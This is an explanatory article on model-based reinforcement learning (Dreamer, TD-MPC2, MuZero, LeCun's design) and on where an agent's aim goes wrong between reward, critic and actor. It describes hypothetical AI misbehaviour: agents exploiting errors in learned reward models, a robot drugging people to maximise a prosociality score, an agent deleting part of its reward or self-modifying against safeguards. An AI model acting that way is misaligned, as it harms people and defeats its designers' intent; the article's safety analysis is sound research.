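# Critic and actor failures in model-based reinforcement learning

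## The parts of a model-based reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can test a course of action before taking it. Such an agent usually has three learned parts: a world model that makes the predictions, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and an actor that is meant to choose what the critic scores highest. Engineers have built robots and game-playing programs this way, and some researchers expect human-level AI to have a similar design. The agent can fail even when its rewards are exactly right, because the critic's estimates may be wrong or the actor may choose something other than what the critic scores highest.

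### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action (or a set of probabilities over actions) for every state.

For example, a robot might fetch coffee in three steps: driving from its owner's desk to the kitchen, filling a cup, and carrying the cup back. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number, the reward, at each step. Here it gives −1 for the drive and −1 for the filling, since both drain the battery, and +10 for the delivery, which ends the task. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor gamma (γ), here 0.9, once for every step of delay. The return from the desk is therefore −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2.

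The true value of a state is the return to expect from it under a stated policy. For the policy of fetching the coffee without delay, the values are these:

| Situation | Action | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the desk | Drive to the kitchen | −1 | 6.2 |
| In the kitchen, cup empty | Fill the cup | −1 | 8 |
| In the kitchen, cup full | Carry it to the desk | +10 | 10 |

A state's value depends on the policy. If the robot can also wait at the desk for a reward of 0, and always does so, the desk is worth 0. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Waiting one step and then fetching the coffee is worth 0.9 × 6.2 = 5.58, so it is better to leave at once. No policy in this world does better than fetching the coffee without delay, so the values in the table are also those of the best policy.

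### The Bellman equation and the temporal-difference update

The quickest way to fill in the last column is from the bottom up. Each value is the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. That is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E is an average over whatever is random. For the kitchen with an empty cup, the equation gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The version for the best policy uses the action that makes the right-hand side largest in each state. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the form for actions, in which Q(s, a) equals the reward plus the discounted average of Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy takes next.

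A real robot meets far too many states for a table, and it does not know the rewards in advance. So a neural network, the critic, estimates the values, and training corrects the estimates step by step with the temporal-difference update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Suppose that partway through training the critic estimates the value of the desk as 2, the kitchen with an empty cup as 5, and the kitchen with a full cup as 10, which is correct. The robot drives to the kitchen and receives −1. The target for the desk is now −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, which exceeds the old estimate by a Bellman error of 1.5. With a learning rate α of 0.5, the estimate for the desk rises from 2 to 2.75. The robot then fills the cup. The target for the kitchen with an empty cup is 8, so its estimate rises from 5 to 6.5. This raises the desk's target on the next trip from 3.5 to 4.85, so the reward for delivery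 gradually affects the estimates for earlier states.

The target of 3.5 was too low because it included the critic's own mistaken estimate for the kitchen. Training a critic on targets that include its own estimates is called bootstrapping. The designers want a small value error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true value. At the desk, this error is still 3.45 after the first update. The update uses only the Bellman error because nobody gives the robot the true values.

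### Three ways to put the parts together

The world model has the simplest training signal. It predicts the next state, the robot records the state that actually follows, and training reduces the difference between the two. The critic learns from targets like the ones above, though they often span several steps. Designs differ most in how they obtain good actions.

The Dreamer agents train an actor on imagined experience. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model compresses each sensory input into a compact code, the latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state, the reward, and whether the episode continues. It must also reconstruct the original input, which keeps the code informative. Training then starts from a remembered situation and lets the actor choose actions while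 the world model predicts the results, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. For each state in this imagined rollout the program computes a target, the λ-return, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in this form:

G(t) = r(t) + γ [ (1 − λ) V(t+1) + λ G(t+1) ]

This target is the one-step target when λ is 0, and when λ is 1 it uses every reward in the rollout and the critic's estimate only at the end. With the coffee robot's half-trained critic and λ = 0.95, a full three-step rollout gives a target of about 6.07 for the desk, which is much closer to the true value of 6.2 than 3.5 is.

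DreamerV3's critic learns to predict these returns on imagined rollouts and, with less weight, on recorded ones. Training makes the actor more likely to choose an action if it led to a higher return than the critic had estimated for that state, and less likely if the return was lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. When the agent acts in the world, it samples actions from the actor, with no lookahead. DreamerV3 sets γ to 0.997, so if every step gave the same reward, the imagined steps would supply only about 5 per cent of the return and the critic's estimate would supply the rest.

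In the newest version, Dreamer 4, the rewards in the rollouts come from a model trained on recorded play. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained the world model on video, then added a policy and a reward predictor, and finally improved the policy only inside the frozen world model. The agent obtained diamonds in Minecraft, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training.

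TD-MPC2 plans afresh at every step. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train a world model that predicts latent states, rewards and values but never reconstructs the input. Its planner, an actor that searches, rolls a candidate sequence of H actions through the model and gives it the score

r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r(H−1) + γᴴ Q(H)

where Q(H) is the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout. The planner samples many sequences, shifts its sampling towards those that scored well, and repeats. It then executes the first action and starts over. For the coffee robot with H = 2 and a correct critic, "drive, fill" scores −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 and "wait, drive" scores −0.9 + 6.48 = 5.58, so the robot drives.

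TD-MPC2 also has a policy network, trained to output actions with a high Q. It suggests some of the candidate sequences and supplies the next action in the critic's temporal-difference targets. The planner therefore chooses the robot's actions, while the critic learns the value of the actions the policy network would choose. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the current critic networks, which score the ends of plans, from the target critics, which supply the bootstrapped training targets. In TD-MPC2, the target critics are slow-moving averages of the current networks, which keeps the training targets from changing abruptly.

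*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) gives TD-MPC2's usual setting as a planning horizon of three steps, with 512 sampled sequences and six rounds of refinement. The paper also tests a planner that uses the same frozen world model without the critic and scores plans by their distance from a goal state. On two classic balancing tasks, this planner's return was close to random at horizons of up to 10 steps, and it needed 20 to 50 steps to swing the pole up. Because the scoring rule also changed, the comparison does not isolate the critic's effect, but it suggests how much a good critic can shorten the planning horizon.

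MuZero, the oldest of the three, searches a tree of possible futures and then trains a policy network to reproduce the outcome of the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gave it a world model whose internal state must yield accurate predictions of reward, value and policy but need not resemble the real state. Each simulation in the search extends one branch from the current position, uses the critic to evaluate the position it reaches, and passes the result back up the branch. The search visits promising moves more often. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

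The visit counts become the policy network's training target. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains that this works because search usually produces better choices than the raw network, so imitating the search improves the network, which then guides the next search better. The critic learns from observed rewards over several steps plus the search's value estimate at the end of them. MuZero's critic influences the policy network only through the search, whereas Dreamer's actor is trained directly to favour whatever its critic scores highly.

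These designs are still in use in late 2026. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaced DreamerV3's world model but kept its actor and critic training, and *DiffDreamer* (2026), on flying quadrotors, takes DreamerV3 as the representative framework. *DPMPC* (2026) uses TD-MPC2's recipe for its world model. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) places the TD-MPC family in MuZero's line because both train their value predictions on states that the model has rolled forward. A more recent departure is to learn the planning procedure. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a network to revise a plan using the critic's score and its gradient (the direction of change to the plan that would raise the score fastest). It matched or beat the strongest existing planners with 9 rollouts per decision, while the strongest competitor used 9,000.

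### LeCun's proposal

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) sketched a more ambitious agent of the same general kind. The position paper includes no experiments on the complete system. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he has since left and is building world models at his own startup, AMI.

LeCun's agent minimises a cost, whereas the agents above maximise reward. The cost of a state is the sum of two terms, the Intrinsic Cost and the Trainable Critic. The Intrinsic Cost measures immediate discomfort, such as pain, hunger or a low battery, and can include social drives and curiosity. Its designers hard-wire it, and learning never changes it. LeCun imposes this restriction to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The Trainable Critic predicts future values of the Intrinsic Cost.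 In reinforcement learning terms, the Intrinsic Cost is a reward function with its sign reversed, and the Trainable Critic is a critic.

To train the critic, the agent stores each state in memory with its time and its Intrinsic Cost. It later retrieves an old state and the cost recorded some steps after it, and trains the critic to predict that cost from the state. In this simplest version, the target is a recorded cost that includes no estimate by the critic, so there is no bootstrapping. LeCun also allows for more elaborate schemes that predict discounted sums of future costs.

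The agent can act in two modes. In the slow mode, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, the cost module adds up their costs, and the actor revises the sequence until the total is low. The agent sends only the first action or two to the robot's motors, then plans again. In the fast mode, a policy network trained to imitate the results of slow planning chooses actions immediately, much as MuZero's network imitates search. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) distinguish this scheme from ordinary reinforcement learning by its known cost function and fully differentiable modules, which let the agent work out the cost of an action without taking it.

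### Byrnes's agent and the two alignment problems

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, described a similar agent a year earlier. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), he expects human-level AI to consist of a world model, a value function (the critic) and a planner, all of which keep learning after deployment. A separate reward function calculator provides the rewards that train the value function.

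Byrnes's value function scores the concepts in the world model, however abstract, whereas the critic in the coffee example scored physical situations. One of his examples of such a concept is the idea of differentiating both sides of an equation. If the agent values "inventing a better microscope" and the planner finds that a smaller laser would make that possible, then "inventing a smaller laser" has to acquire value too. Without this, Byrnes argues, the agent could not break a problem into subproblems. The reward function takes whatever input its programmers give it, perhaps only whether someone is pressing a button. It may not score an idea that the value function rates highly, and this mismatch is one of several reasons he expects the two functions to diverge.

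Byrnes defines two problems on this basis. Outer alignment is the problem that the reward function may differ from what the designers want. If the coffee robot earns its +10 whenever a sensor registers a full cup on the desk, it can earn the reward by delivering a cup of cold water. Inner alignment is the problem that the value function may differ from the sum of the rewards. Even with a perfect sensor, the robot could come to value standing in the kitchen more than the coming rewards justify. Byrnes doubts that the split helps much in finding solutions, since the approaches he thinks most promising cut across both problems.

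Neither definition covers the planner. Byrnes assumes that the agent's goals are whatever its value function rates highly, and he has no separate term for a planner that pursues something else. A commenter first named this case in 2023, in a reply to his critique of LeCun's proposal, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

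## Three places where the agent's aim can go wrong

In the comments under *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes remarked that anyone who works on model-based agents can count on having separate data structures for the world model and the critic. Both may be unreadable, but engineers know where each sits in memory and how training updates it, and that changes which interventions they might consider. A commenter found the labels confusing, because an actor and a critic will each very likely contain a specialised world model and some planning ability, so the actor may end up favouring things that the critic does not score highly.

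Byrnes replied that his argument did not depend on this. In the failure he has in mind, the planner, critic and world model all perform their usual functions, and the system makes and carries out a plan to kill people. He calls this the central failure of model-based reinforcement learning and regards it as unsolved. He distinguishes it from "more exotic" possibilities, such as a complete planning agent hidden inside the world model, which he thinks are unlikely in these systems and can be mitigated.

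The commenter agreed that a wrong reward is probably the first problem to address, but did not accept that planning inside the critic, or evaluation inside the actor, is exotic. Training pushes the critic towards predicting the return from the actor's future choices, and pushes the actor towards whatever the critic scores highest, so each part's target depends on the other. The coffee robot's desk is worth 6.2 if the actor sets off at once and 0 if it always waits, so no critic can value the desk correctly without in effect predicting what the actor will do. From this the commenter identified two more "non-exotic alignment failures". The critic may not have converged to a good approximation of the true value function, and the actor may not have converged to maximising the critic's output and may maximise something else.

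Given the circular definitions, ordinary approximation error in either part is enough to cause a failure, so neither failure requires a hidden agent. The definitions do not prove that either failure will happen.

### The three gaps

The agent's aim can go wrong in three places. The intention-to-reward gap is the difference between what the designers want and what the reward function rewards. The reward-to-critic gap is the difference between the true values, which follow from the reward function, and the critic's estimates of them. The critic-to-actor gap is the difference between the action the critic scores highest and the action the actor takes.

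Byrnes's outer alignment problem is the intention-to-reward gap, and his inner alignment problem is the reward-to-critic gap. He keeps this division in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AGI that he last revised in January 2026. He writes there that an agent aligned in both ways will judge a plan good and carry it out if and only if the plan fits the programmer's intentions. The claim that the agent will carry out the plan depends on the critic-to-actor gap being closed. That may be a reasonable assumption for the agent he describes, in which a high score triggers the action, but the gap is not guaranteed to be closed when the actor is trained as a separate network.

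### When the reward is itself a learned model

LeCun doesn't explain how to build the social drives in his agent's Intrinsic Cost, so Byrnes proposed a method. Paid workers watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with people, are people nearby feeling joy, does the robot have human company, is someone praising it, and is someone in pain? A weighted average combines the ratings into a score, which pain lowers. The designers train a network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, to predict the score from the frame, then freeze it and install it in the Intrinsic Cost.

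Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips until, in their delirium, they thank it for continuing. The situation includes company, praise and joyful faces, and nobody is in pain, so the model might well give it the highest score. The critic may predict that score perfectly, and the planner may find the plan that scores highest. Better learning in either the critic or the planner only makes this outcome more likely. Byrnes offers the case as an illustration of this kind of failure, not as a forecast.

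In Byrnes's other example, the fault lies more with the network than with the questions. An agent that scores well by watching films of happy people might start editing its own films and discover that some strange texture, unlike anything in the frames workers rated, scores far higher than any real scene. Byrnes treats the score model's extrapolation from rated frames and the critic's extrapolation from past costs as two distinct problems, which he matches to outer and inner alignment respectively.

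One reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's latent state instead of raw video. Byrnes granted that this might make it easier for the score model to extrapolate, but the raters would then have to label latent states they cannot read, and a frozen module would have to keep working as the world model learns and its latent states change. Another reader thought the heroin case showed only that the objective was badly chosen, and proposed scoring outcomes by how people today would judge them if they were properly informed and not manipulated. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's sketch is easy to improve, but made the stronger claim that nobody has a version that gives good reason to expect safety.

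Developers of language models already train them on scores from a reward model, a network that learns to predict how good an output is. They usually test the reward model by measuring its accuracy on a sample of outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows with a small example how this test can mislead. A generator has three possible outputs, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and produces them 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the time. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly but gives its highest score to the rare, worst one. Average quality starts at about 0.74. If training fully maximises the score, the generator produces only the worst output, and average quality falls to 0.4.

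How bad can this get, for a given average error? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a language model that produces candidate responses and a selection rule that picks one with the help of a reward model. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the responses the language model ordinarily gives. Let C measure how rare the good responses are; if there is a single best response, which the model produces with probability p, then C is 1/p. They prove that for every selection rule there is some case in which it falls short of a good policy by at least

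¼ × ε × √C

With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the shortfall is 0.25, or 2.5 times the typical error. A response that appears once in 100 samples can have an error of 1 and add only 0.01 to the mean squared error. If the reward model is perfect on everything else, the root-mean-square error is then 0.1.

More data does not remove the problem if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a bound of the same kind for any learner. The bound has a term that shrinks as the data grow, plus a constant term set by the average squared error that remains.

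These theorems describe the worst case and don't establish how often real reward models fail this way, but some do. Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, on a standard set of grade-school math problems. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, although the chosen answers had high scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compared benchmark scores with the results of using the reward models in training. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good language models. When the reward model and the language model being trained had started from different base models, even top-scoring reward models often did not help.

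Some errors in a learned reward are systematic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward models that reward useful steps as though they were goals. Their example has a waiting state with zero reward, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 for each step spent on it, and a goal that gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the waiting state. If the wait lasts 98 steps on average and the goal's reward is 100, going round the circuit earns an average of 99 every 100 steps, or 0.99 per step. Suppose the reward model is correct except that it gives the stepping stone a reward of 5. Under the learned reward, staying on the stone earns 5 per step and the circuit earns 1.05, so the best policy is to stay there forever. That policy's true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

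This mistake could plausibly arise when a reward is learned from people's preferences between short clips of behaviour. People tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, but the standard method assumes that they count only what happens within the clip. Marklund and colleagues show that with single-transition clips and unlimited data, the method recovers the value function, up to a constant, and treats it as the reward. They expect the same problem when high rewards are hard to revisit and useful intermediate states are easy to stay in, but they have proved it only for the three-state example.

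### What a correct critic would be

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, had found a related confusion of reward with value in Byrnes's own threat model. Byrnes first defined the inner alignment problem as a difference between the value function and the reward function. Demski replied that nobody should want the two to be equal. A correct critic solves the Bellman equation for the given reward function and world model, so it is a different function from the reward.

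His example was an agent that is rewarded for being high up. Suppose the reward at each step is the agent's height in metres and γ is 0.9. The top of a 3-metre slide gives a reward of 3 now and nothing afterwards, so its value is 3. A ledge 1 metre up, where the agent can stay forever, gives only 1 per step but has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the critic copied the reward, the agent would choose the slide over the ledge.

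Byrnes said he had been thinking of a planner that imagines an entire future and a critic that rates it as a whole. For example, someone puts on their shoes because they imagine eating candy ten minutes later, and the critic predicts how rewarding the candy will be. Demski answered that even in this setup, the reward function gives a number for each moment while the critic gives one total, which should include what happens after the imagined part ends, such as the slump after the candy. Byrnes conceded the point and changed his definition to the sum of the rewards.

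No large network will solve the Bellman equation exactly, so the question remains how close is close enough. Demski asked for reliably good predictions, meaning ones that are good on average and catastrophically bad with at most very low probability. He tried to express this as a distance, requiring the critic to be closer to the true value function than any altered version of that function that would have catastrophic consequences. He was not satisfied with the formula, which does not say what distance to use, but his requirement fits the results on reward models, where a large error went unnoticed because the average error was small.

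*RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, July 2026) describes a case that an average over past experience could not catch. If one component of the reward function has never fired, it has had no influence on the critic, and the critic's record so far shows no sign of the omission. A sufficiently capable agent might delete that component, since nothing the agent currently favours depends on it, and later meet the situation the component was for.

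Byrnes suggested in the exchange with Demski that closeness to the true values may be the wrong requirement. If the agent does nothing whenever its best option scores below zero, the designers need only ensure that every catastrophic action scores below zero. The critic could be badly wrong about everything else, so this standard allows more ordinary errors than Demski's, though it is just as strict about dangerous ones. The agent would also have to act often enough to be useful, and it must not want to modify itself in ways that undo the arrangement.

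### Two faults that cancel

A single decision can show how the reward-to-critic and critic-to-actor gaps interact. Suppose an agent chooses once among actions A, B and C, whose true values are 10, 8 and 2. The reward function matches exactly what the designers want. The loss is the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken.

| State of the parts | Critic's scores for A, B, C | Actor's choice | Actor suboptimality | Loss |
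|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact critic, faulty actor | 10, 8, 2 | B | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty critic, exact actor | 9, 8, 12 | C | 0 | 8 |
| Faulty critic, faulty actor | 9, 8, 12 | A | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, the critic wrongly scores C highest, but the actor fails to find C and settles on A. The agent does as well as it could, even though both of its parts are faulty. Improving only the actor would turn the last row into the middle one and raise the loss from 0 to 8. Repairing only the critic would do no harm here, as long as the actor still missed C and took the better of the other two.

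Writing Q for the true value and Q̂ for the critic's score, the loss splits into three terms:

loss = [Q(best) − Q̂(best)] + [Q̂(best) − Q̂(chosen)] + [Q̂(chosen) − Q(chosen)]

The first term is the critic's underestimate of the best action, and the third is its overestimate of the chosen one. The middle term never exceeds the actor suboptimality. For the faulty critic with an exact actor, the terms are 1, −3 and 10, for a total of 8. When the actor picks A, they are 1, 0 and −1, for a total of 0.

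Only the errors on two actions enter the sum. A critic that gave 110, 108 and 102 would be wrong by 100 on every action, but an exact actor would still choose A because the two errors cancel. A critic that gave 8.9, 9.1 and 2 would be wrong by at most 1.1, but the actor would choose B. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) similarly observes that, for continuous actions, the choice depends more on how smoothly the error varies between actions than on its maximum size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of learned rewards, also places the danger in the error at the output that optimisation selects. A planner that searches for the highest score is, in effect, also searching for the critic's largest overestimates.

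*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) bears on how long an agent can go on missing C. It studies policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, in cases where the reward is wrong only on outputs that the policy rarely produces. The paper proves that the resulting policy stays close to the one that the true reward would have produced, even if every output contributes to each update. But the proof covers a fixed period of training, and the initial probability it allows for the misjudged outputs shrinks exponentially as that period gets longer. For a given initial probability, the proof therefore guarantees the protection in the last row of the table only for a limited time.

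A wrong score can even help the actor. The same analysis shows that a policy can stay near a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time if it starts out much more likely to produce that output than the best one. In the example, if the actor starts with B far more likely than A, a critic that underrates B may bring it to A sooner than an exact critic would. Shang and colleagues prove this for errors in the reward, using simple policies with a single input and exact gradients. Applying the result to critics is an extrapolation, though a natural one, because the actor in such a method responds to whatever score it receives.

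### Mesa-optimisation and plain incompetence

The word "exotic" in the 2023 exchange refers to an idea from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good network weights. If the network it finds also searches this way, using an objective of its own, it is a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues coined "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the network's objective to the training objective. Byrnes borrowed the term for the critic, and he warns his readers about the two uses.

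A critic failure requires no such search. The critic that gives C a score of 12 may be just a function from inputs to numbers that outputs one wrong number. An actor failure can be equally simple. A policy network may have learned to choose B without ever comparing it with the alternatives.

The border is harder to draw for an agent like TD-MPC2. Its planner searches for high scores, but engineers wrote that search, so it did not emerge from training. However, a large part of the objective comes from a critic whose values are learned, not specified by programmers. Such an agent has half of what defines a mesa-optimiser, which may be why Byrnes found the borrowed term apt. A bad critic in a planning agent can therefore have the consequences people fear from mesa-optimisation, even though all the agent's parts are visible.

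TreeQN, an agent that Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote, is a harder case still. Its critic runs a tree search to compute the value of an action. TreeQN's designers built that search in, but Hubinger and colleagues add that an ordinary critic network, if large enough, might learn a similar one. By the 2019 definition, that critic would be a mesa-optimiser. It would also be a failed critic, with a reward-to-critic gap, if its search favoured some other goal and distorted the values, but not if the values were accurate. Mesa-optimisation concerns a network's internal mechanism and the gaps concern its outputs, so one fault can be both. The commenter's point about planning inside the critic is best read as a claim that such planning is unsurprising, and harmless until it distorts the scores.

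Incompetence needs a different test. If the coffee robot's wheel slips and it spills the cup, its critic and actor may both be free of fault. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may travel skilfully to the red objects or fail to get anywhere. Only the skilful trip shows a wrong aim. The best-known real example of skilful behaviour with a wrong aim is the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent ran competently past the coin it was supposed to collect.

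A single decision can't show whether an actor made a random error or was pursuing another aim. If it takes B when the critic scores A higher, it loses 2 either way. Over a hundred decisions, random errors would show no pattern, whereas an actor that always took the option with the lowest battery use would be maximising battery life. Actor suboptimality measures only the size of the loss, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. The commenter's definition of actor failure requires the actor to "maximize something else", which implies a consistent aim, but the definition of critic failure requires only that the critic has not converged, which random error would satisfy. Random error in the critic still leads to directed behaviour, because a planner that picks the highest score will competently pursue C even if C's score of 12 resulted only from too little training.

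*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) used an earlier term for most of these failures, the "reward-result gap", which is the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent's behaviour seems to maximise. The causes it lists include sparse rewards, stalled training, too little exploration and adversarial inputs. The term is useful for noticing that something has gone wrong after the designers have set the reward, but it doesn't identify which part to repair. The A, B and C example shows why that matters.

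Too little exploration can make both gaps appear closed. Suppose the coffee robot can also wait in the kitchen for a reward of 0, and its actor always waits. Under this policy the kitchen is worth 0, so driving there is worth −1 and waiting at the desk is worth 0. A critic with these values is exactly right about this actor, and at the desk the actor takes the action with the highest score. The robot still misses a return of 6.2 because of a fault in a state it never reaches. In the kitchen with a full cup, the actor would wait, even though carrying the cup to the desk is worth 10. An actor that maximises an exact critic of its own policy in every state has the best policy, so a gap must be open somewhere. An engineer who measures only the states the robot visits will not find it.

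The world model can also cause the failure. For example, it may predict a full cup when the real cup will be empty. The critic gives the imagined full cup its correct value of 10, the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and the robot delivers nothing. If the critic is defined as scoring states, neither it nor the planner has made a mistake. Under Byrnes's definition, however, the critic scores plans, so it scored this plan too high and the fault counts as a reward-to-critic gap. Byrnes admitted to Demski that he had been vague about whether a value function scores states or plans. For locating a fault, it is more useful to define the critic as scoring states or actions and to test the world model separately, because more training on rewards will not correct the prediction about the cup.

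## Why a critic may not reach the true values

For a given policy, only the true values satisfy the Bellman equation in every state, so a critic with zero Bellman error everywhere is exactly right. In practice, training makes the error small rather than zero, and only on the data the agent has, so the critic's values can still be far from the true ones.

### Errors that cancel

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain the problem with an identity. For a fixed policy,

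Bellman error = value error now − γ × expected value error one step later

The coffee robot's half-trained critic undervalued the desk by 4.2 and the kitchen with an empty cup by 3. The Bellman error at the desk was only −4.2 − 0.9 × (−3) = −1.5, because the kitchen's low estimate cancelled most of the desk's error.

When γ is 0.99, the errors in successive value estimates can cancel almost completely in the Bellman error. If a critic's estimates are all too high by 100, its Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. Suppose a second critic's estimates are off by +1 or −1 at random, independently for each state. Its Bellman error has a size of 0.01 when two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they differ, which is also 1 on average. The two critics have the same average Bellman error, but the first critic's estimates are wrong by 100 times as much.

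The identity also works in reverse. The value error in a state is 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error over the states and actions the policy will go on to visit, with sooner ones counting for more. If the average size of the Bellman error is B, the average size of the value error lies between

B/(1 + γ) and B/(1 − γ)

For B = 1 and γ = 0.99, the range is about 0.5 to 100. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, the upper limit is 333. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that some critic reaches the upper limit in any world and under any policy, so nobody can tighten the bound without further assumptions.

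### One missing transition

These bounds assume that the Bellman error is known for every state and action the policy will visit. Real datasets have gaps, and one gap is enough to remove the upper limit on the value error. Fujimoto and colleagues' smallest example has two states and a reward that is always 0, so both true values are 0. The data contain only the transition from the first state to the second. Suppose the critic gives the first state 99 and the second 100. With γ at 0.99, the Bellman error on the recorded transition is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, yet the first state's value is wrong by 99. Any other pair of values in the same ratio also gives a Bellman error of 0, and the data include no transition from the second state to constrain its value. Conversely, estimates of 0 and −100 give a Bellman error of 99, although the first state's value is correct.

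Fujimoto and colleagues then looked for the same effect in five simulated robots. They took a skilled policy for each robot and trained critics to predict its returns in three ways:

- Bellman residual minimisation reduces the Bellman error directly, by adjusting both the current estimate and the later estimate in its target.
- Fitted Q-evaluation freezes the later estimate, adjusts only the current one, and refreshes the frozen copy from time to time.
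- Monte Carlo training fits the returns that the policy actually earned, with no bootstrapping.

On a million steps of the policy's own behaviour, Bellman residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error and Monte Carlo training had the highest. Yet the critics with the lowest Bellman error typically had the highest value error. The gap was much larger when the data came from noisy versions of the policy. The table gives results for two of the robots. "Noisy" means that half the actions were random and the rest were perturbed. Bellman errors are mean squares, and value errors are fractions of the average true value.

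| Robot and data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, policy's own data | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy data | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, policy's own data | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisy data | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

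On the humanoid's noisy data, residual minimisation removed nearly all of the Bellman error, but its predictions were still off by 63 per cent. The next action the policy would choose was often missing from the data, so training could change the estimate for that action until the two sides of the Bellman equation agreed, as with 99 and 100. Fitted Q-evaluation cannot adjust its target this way. It relies on the network generalising reasonably well to actions missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a round of fitted Q-evaluation reduces the largest error on the recorded data if the targets are already accurate enough.

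The critic's own training loss was no better a guide to value error. The Bellman error did correlate strongly with value error among critics trained by the same method on the policy's own data. An engineer might reasonably monitor it during a single run of that kind, but it is not a reliable way to choose between critics trained in different ways.

### How training can diverge

Freezing the target for a while does not guarantee good estimates either. Under some conditions, bootstrapping moves a critic further from the true values with every update. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give a small example in which a critic has a single adjustable weight, w, and values one state at w and another at 2w. The first state leads to the second with a reward of 0.

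Let w start at 10, with γ close to 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The estimates are 10 and 20, so the first state looks undervalued by nearly 10, and the update raises w to nearly 11. This also raises the second state's estimate to nearly 22. The next time the transition occurs, the error is nearly 11 instead of 10, and w rises to about 12.1. Each update multiplies w by

1 + α(2γ − 1)

which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.5. A smaller learning rate α slows the growth but cannot stop it.

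The failure needs three conditions, which Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the deadly triad. The first is function approximation, which makes the two estimates share a weight, so raising one raises the other. The second is bootstrapping, which puts the second estimate into the first one's target. The third is off-policy data, meaning data that do not come from the policy whose values the critic is learning. Here the data include the step into the second state but not the step out of it, and training on that missing step would normally pull w back down.

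*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a complete two-state world of this kind. The second state leads back to itself, γ is 0.99 and 99 per cent of the data come from the first state. The true values are all 0 and the critic can represent them exactly, but training pushes it away from them. If the estimates are again w and 2w, an update from the first state raises w by 0.98αw and an update from the second lowers it by 0.04αw, so w grows on average if more than about 4 per cent of the updates start in the first state. An agent in this world would spend almost all its time in the second state, and training on its own experience would bring w to 0.

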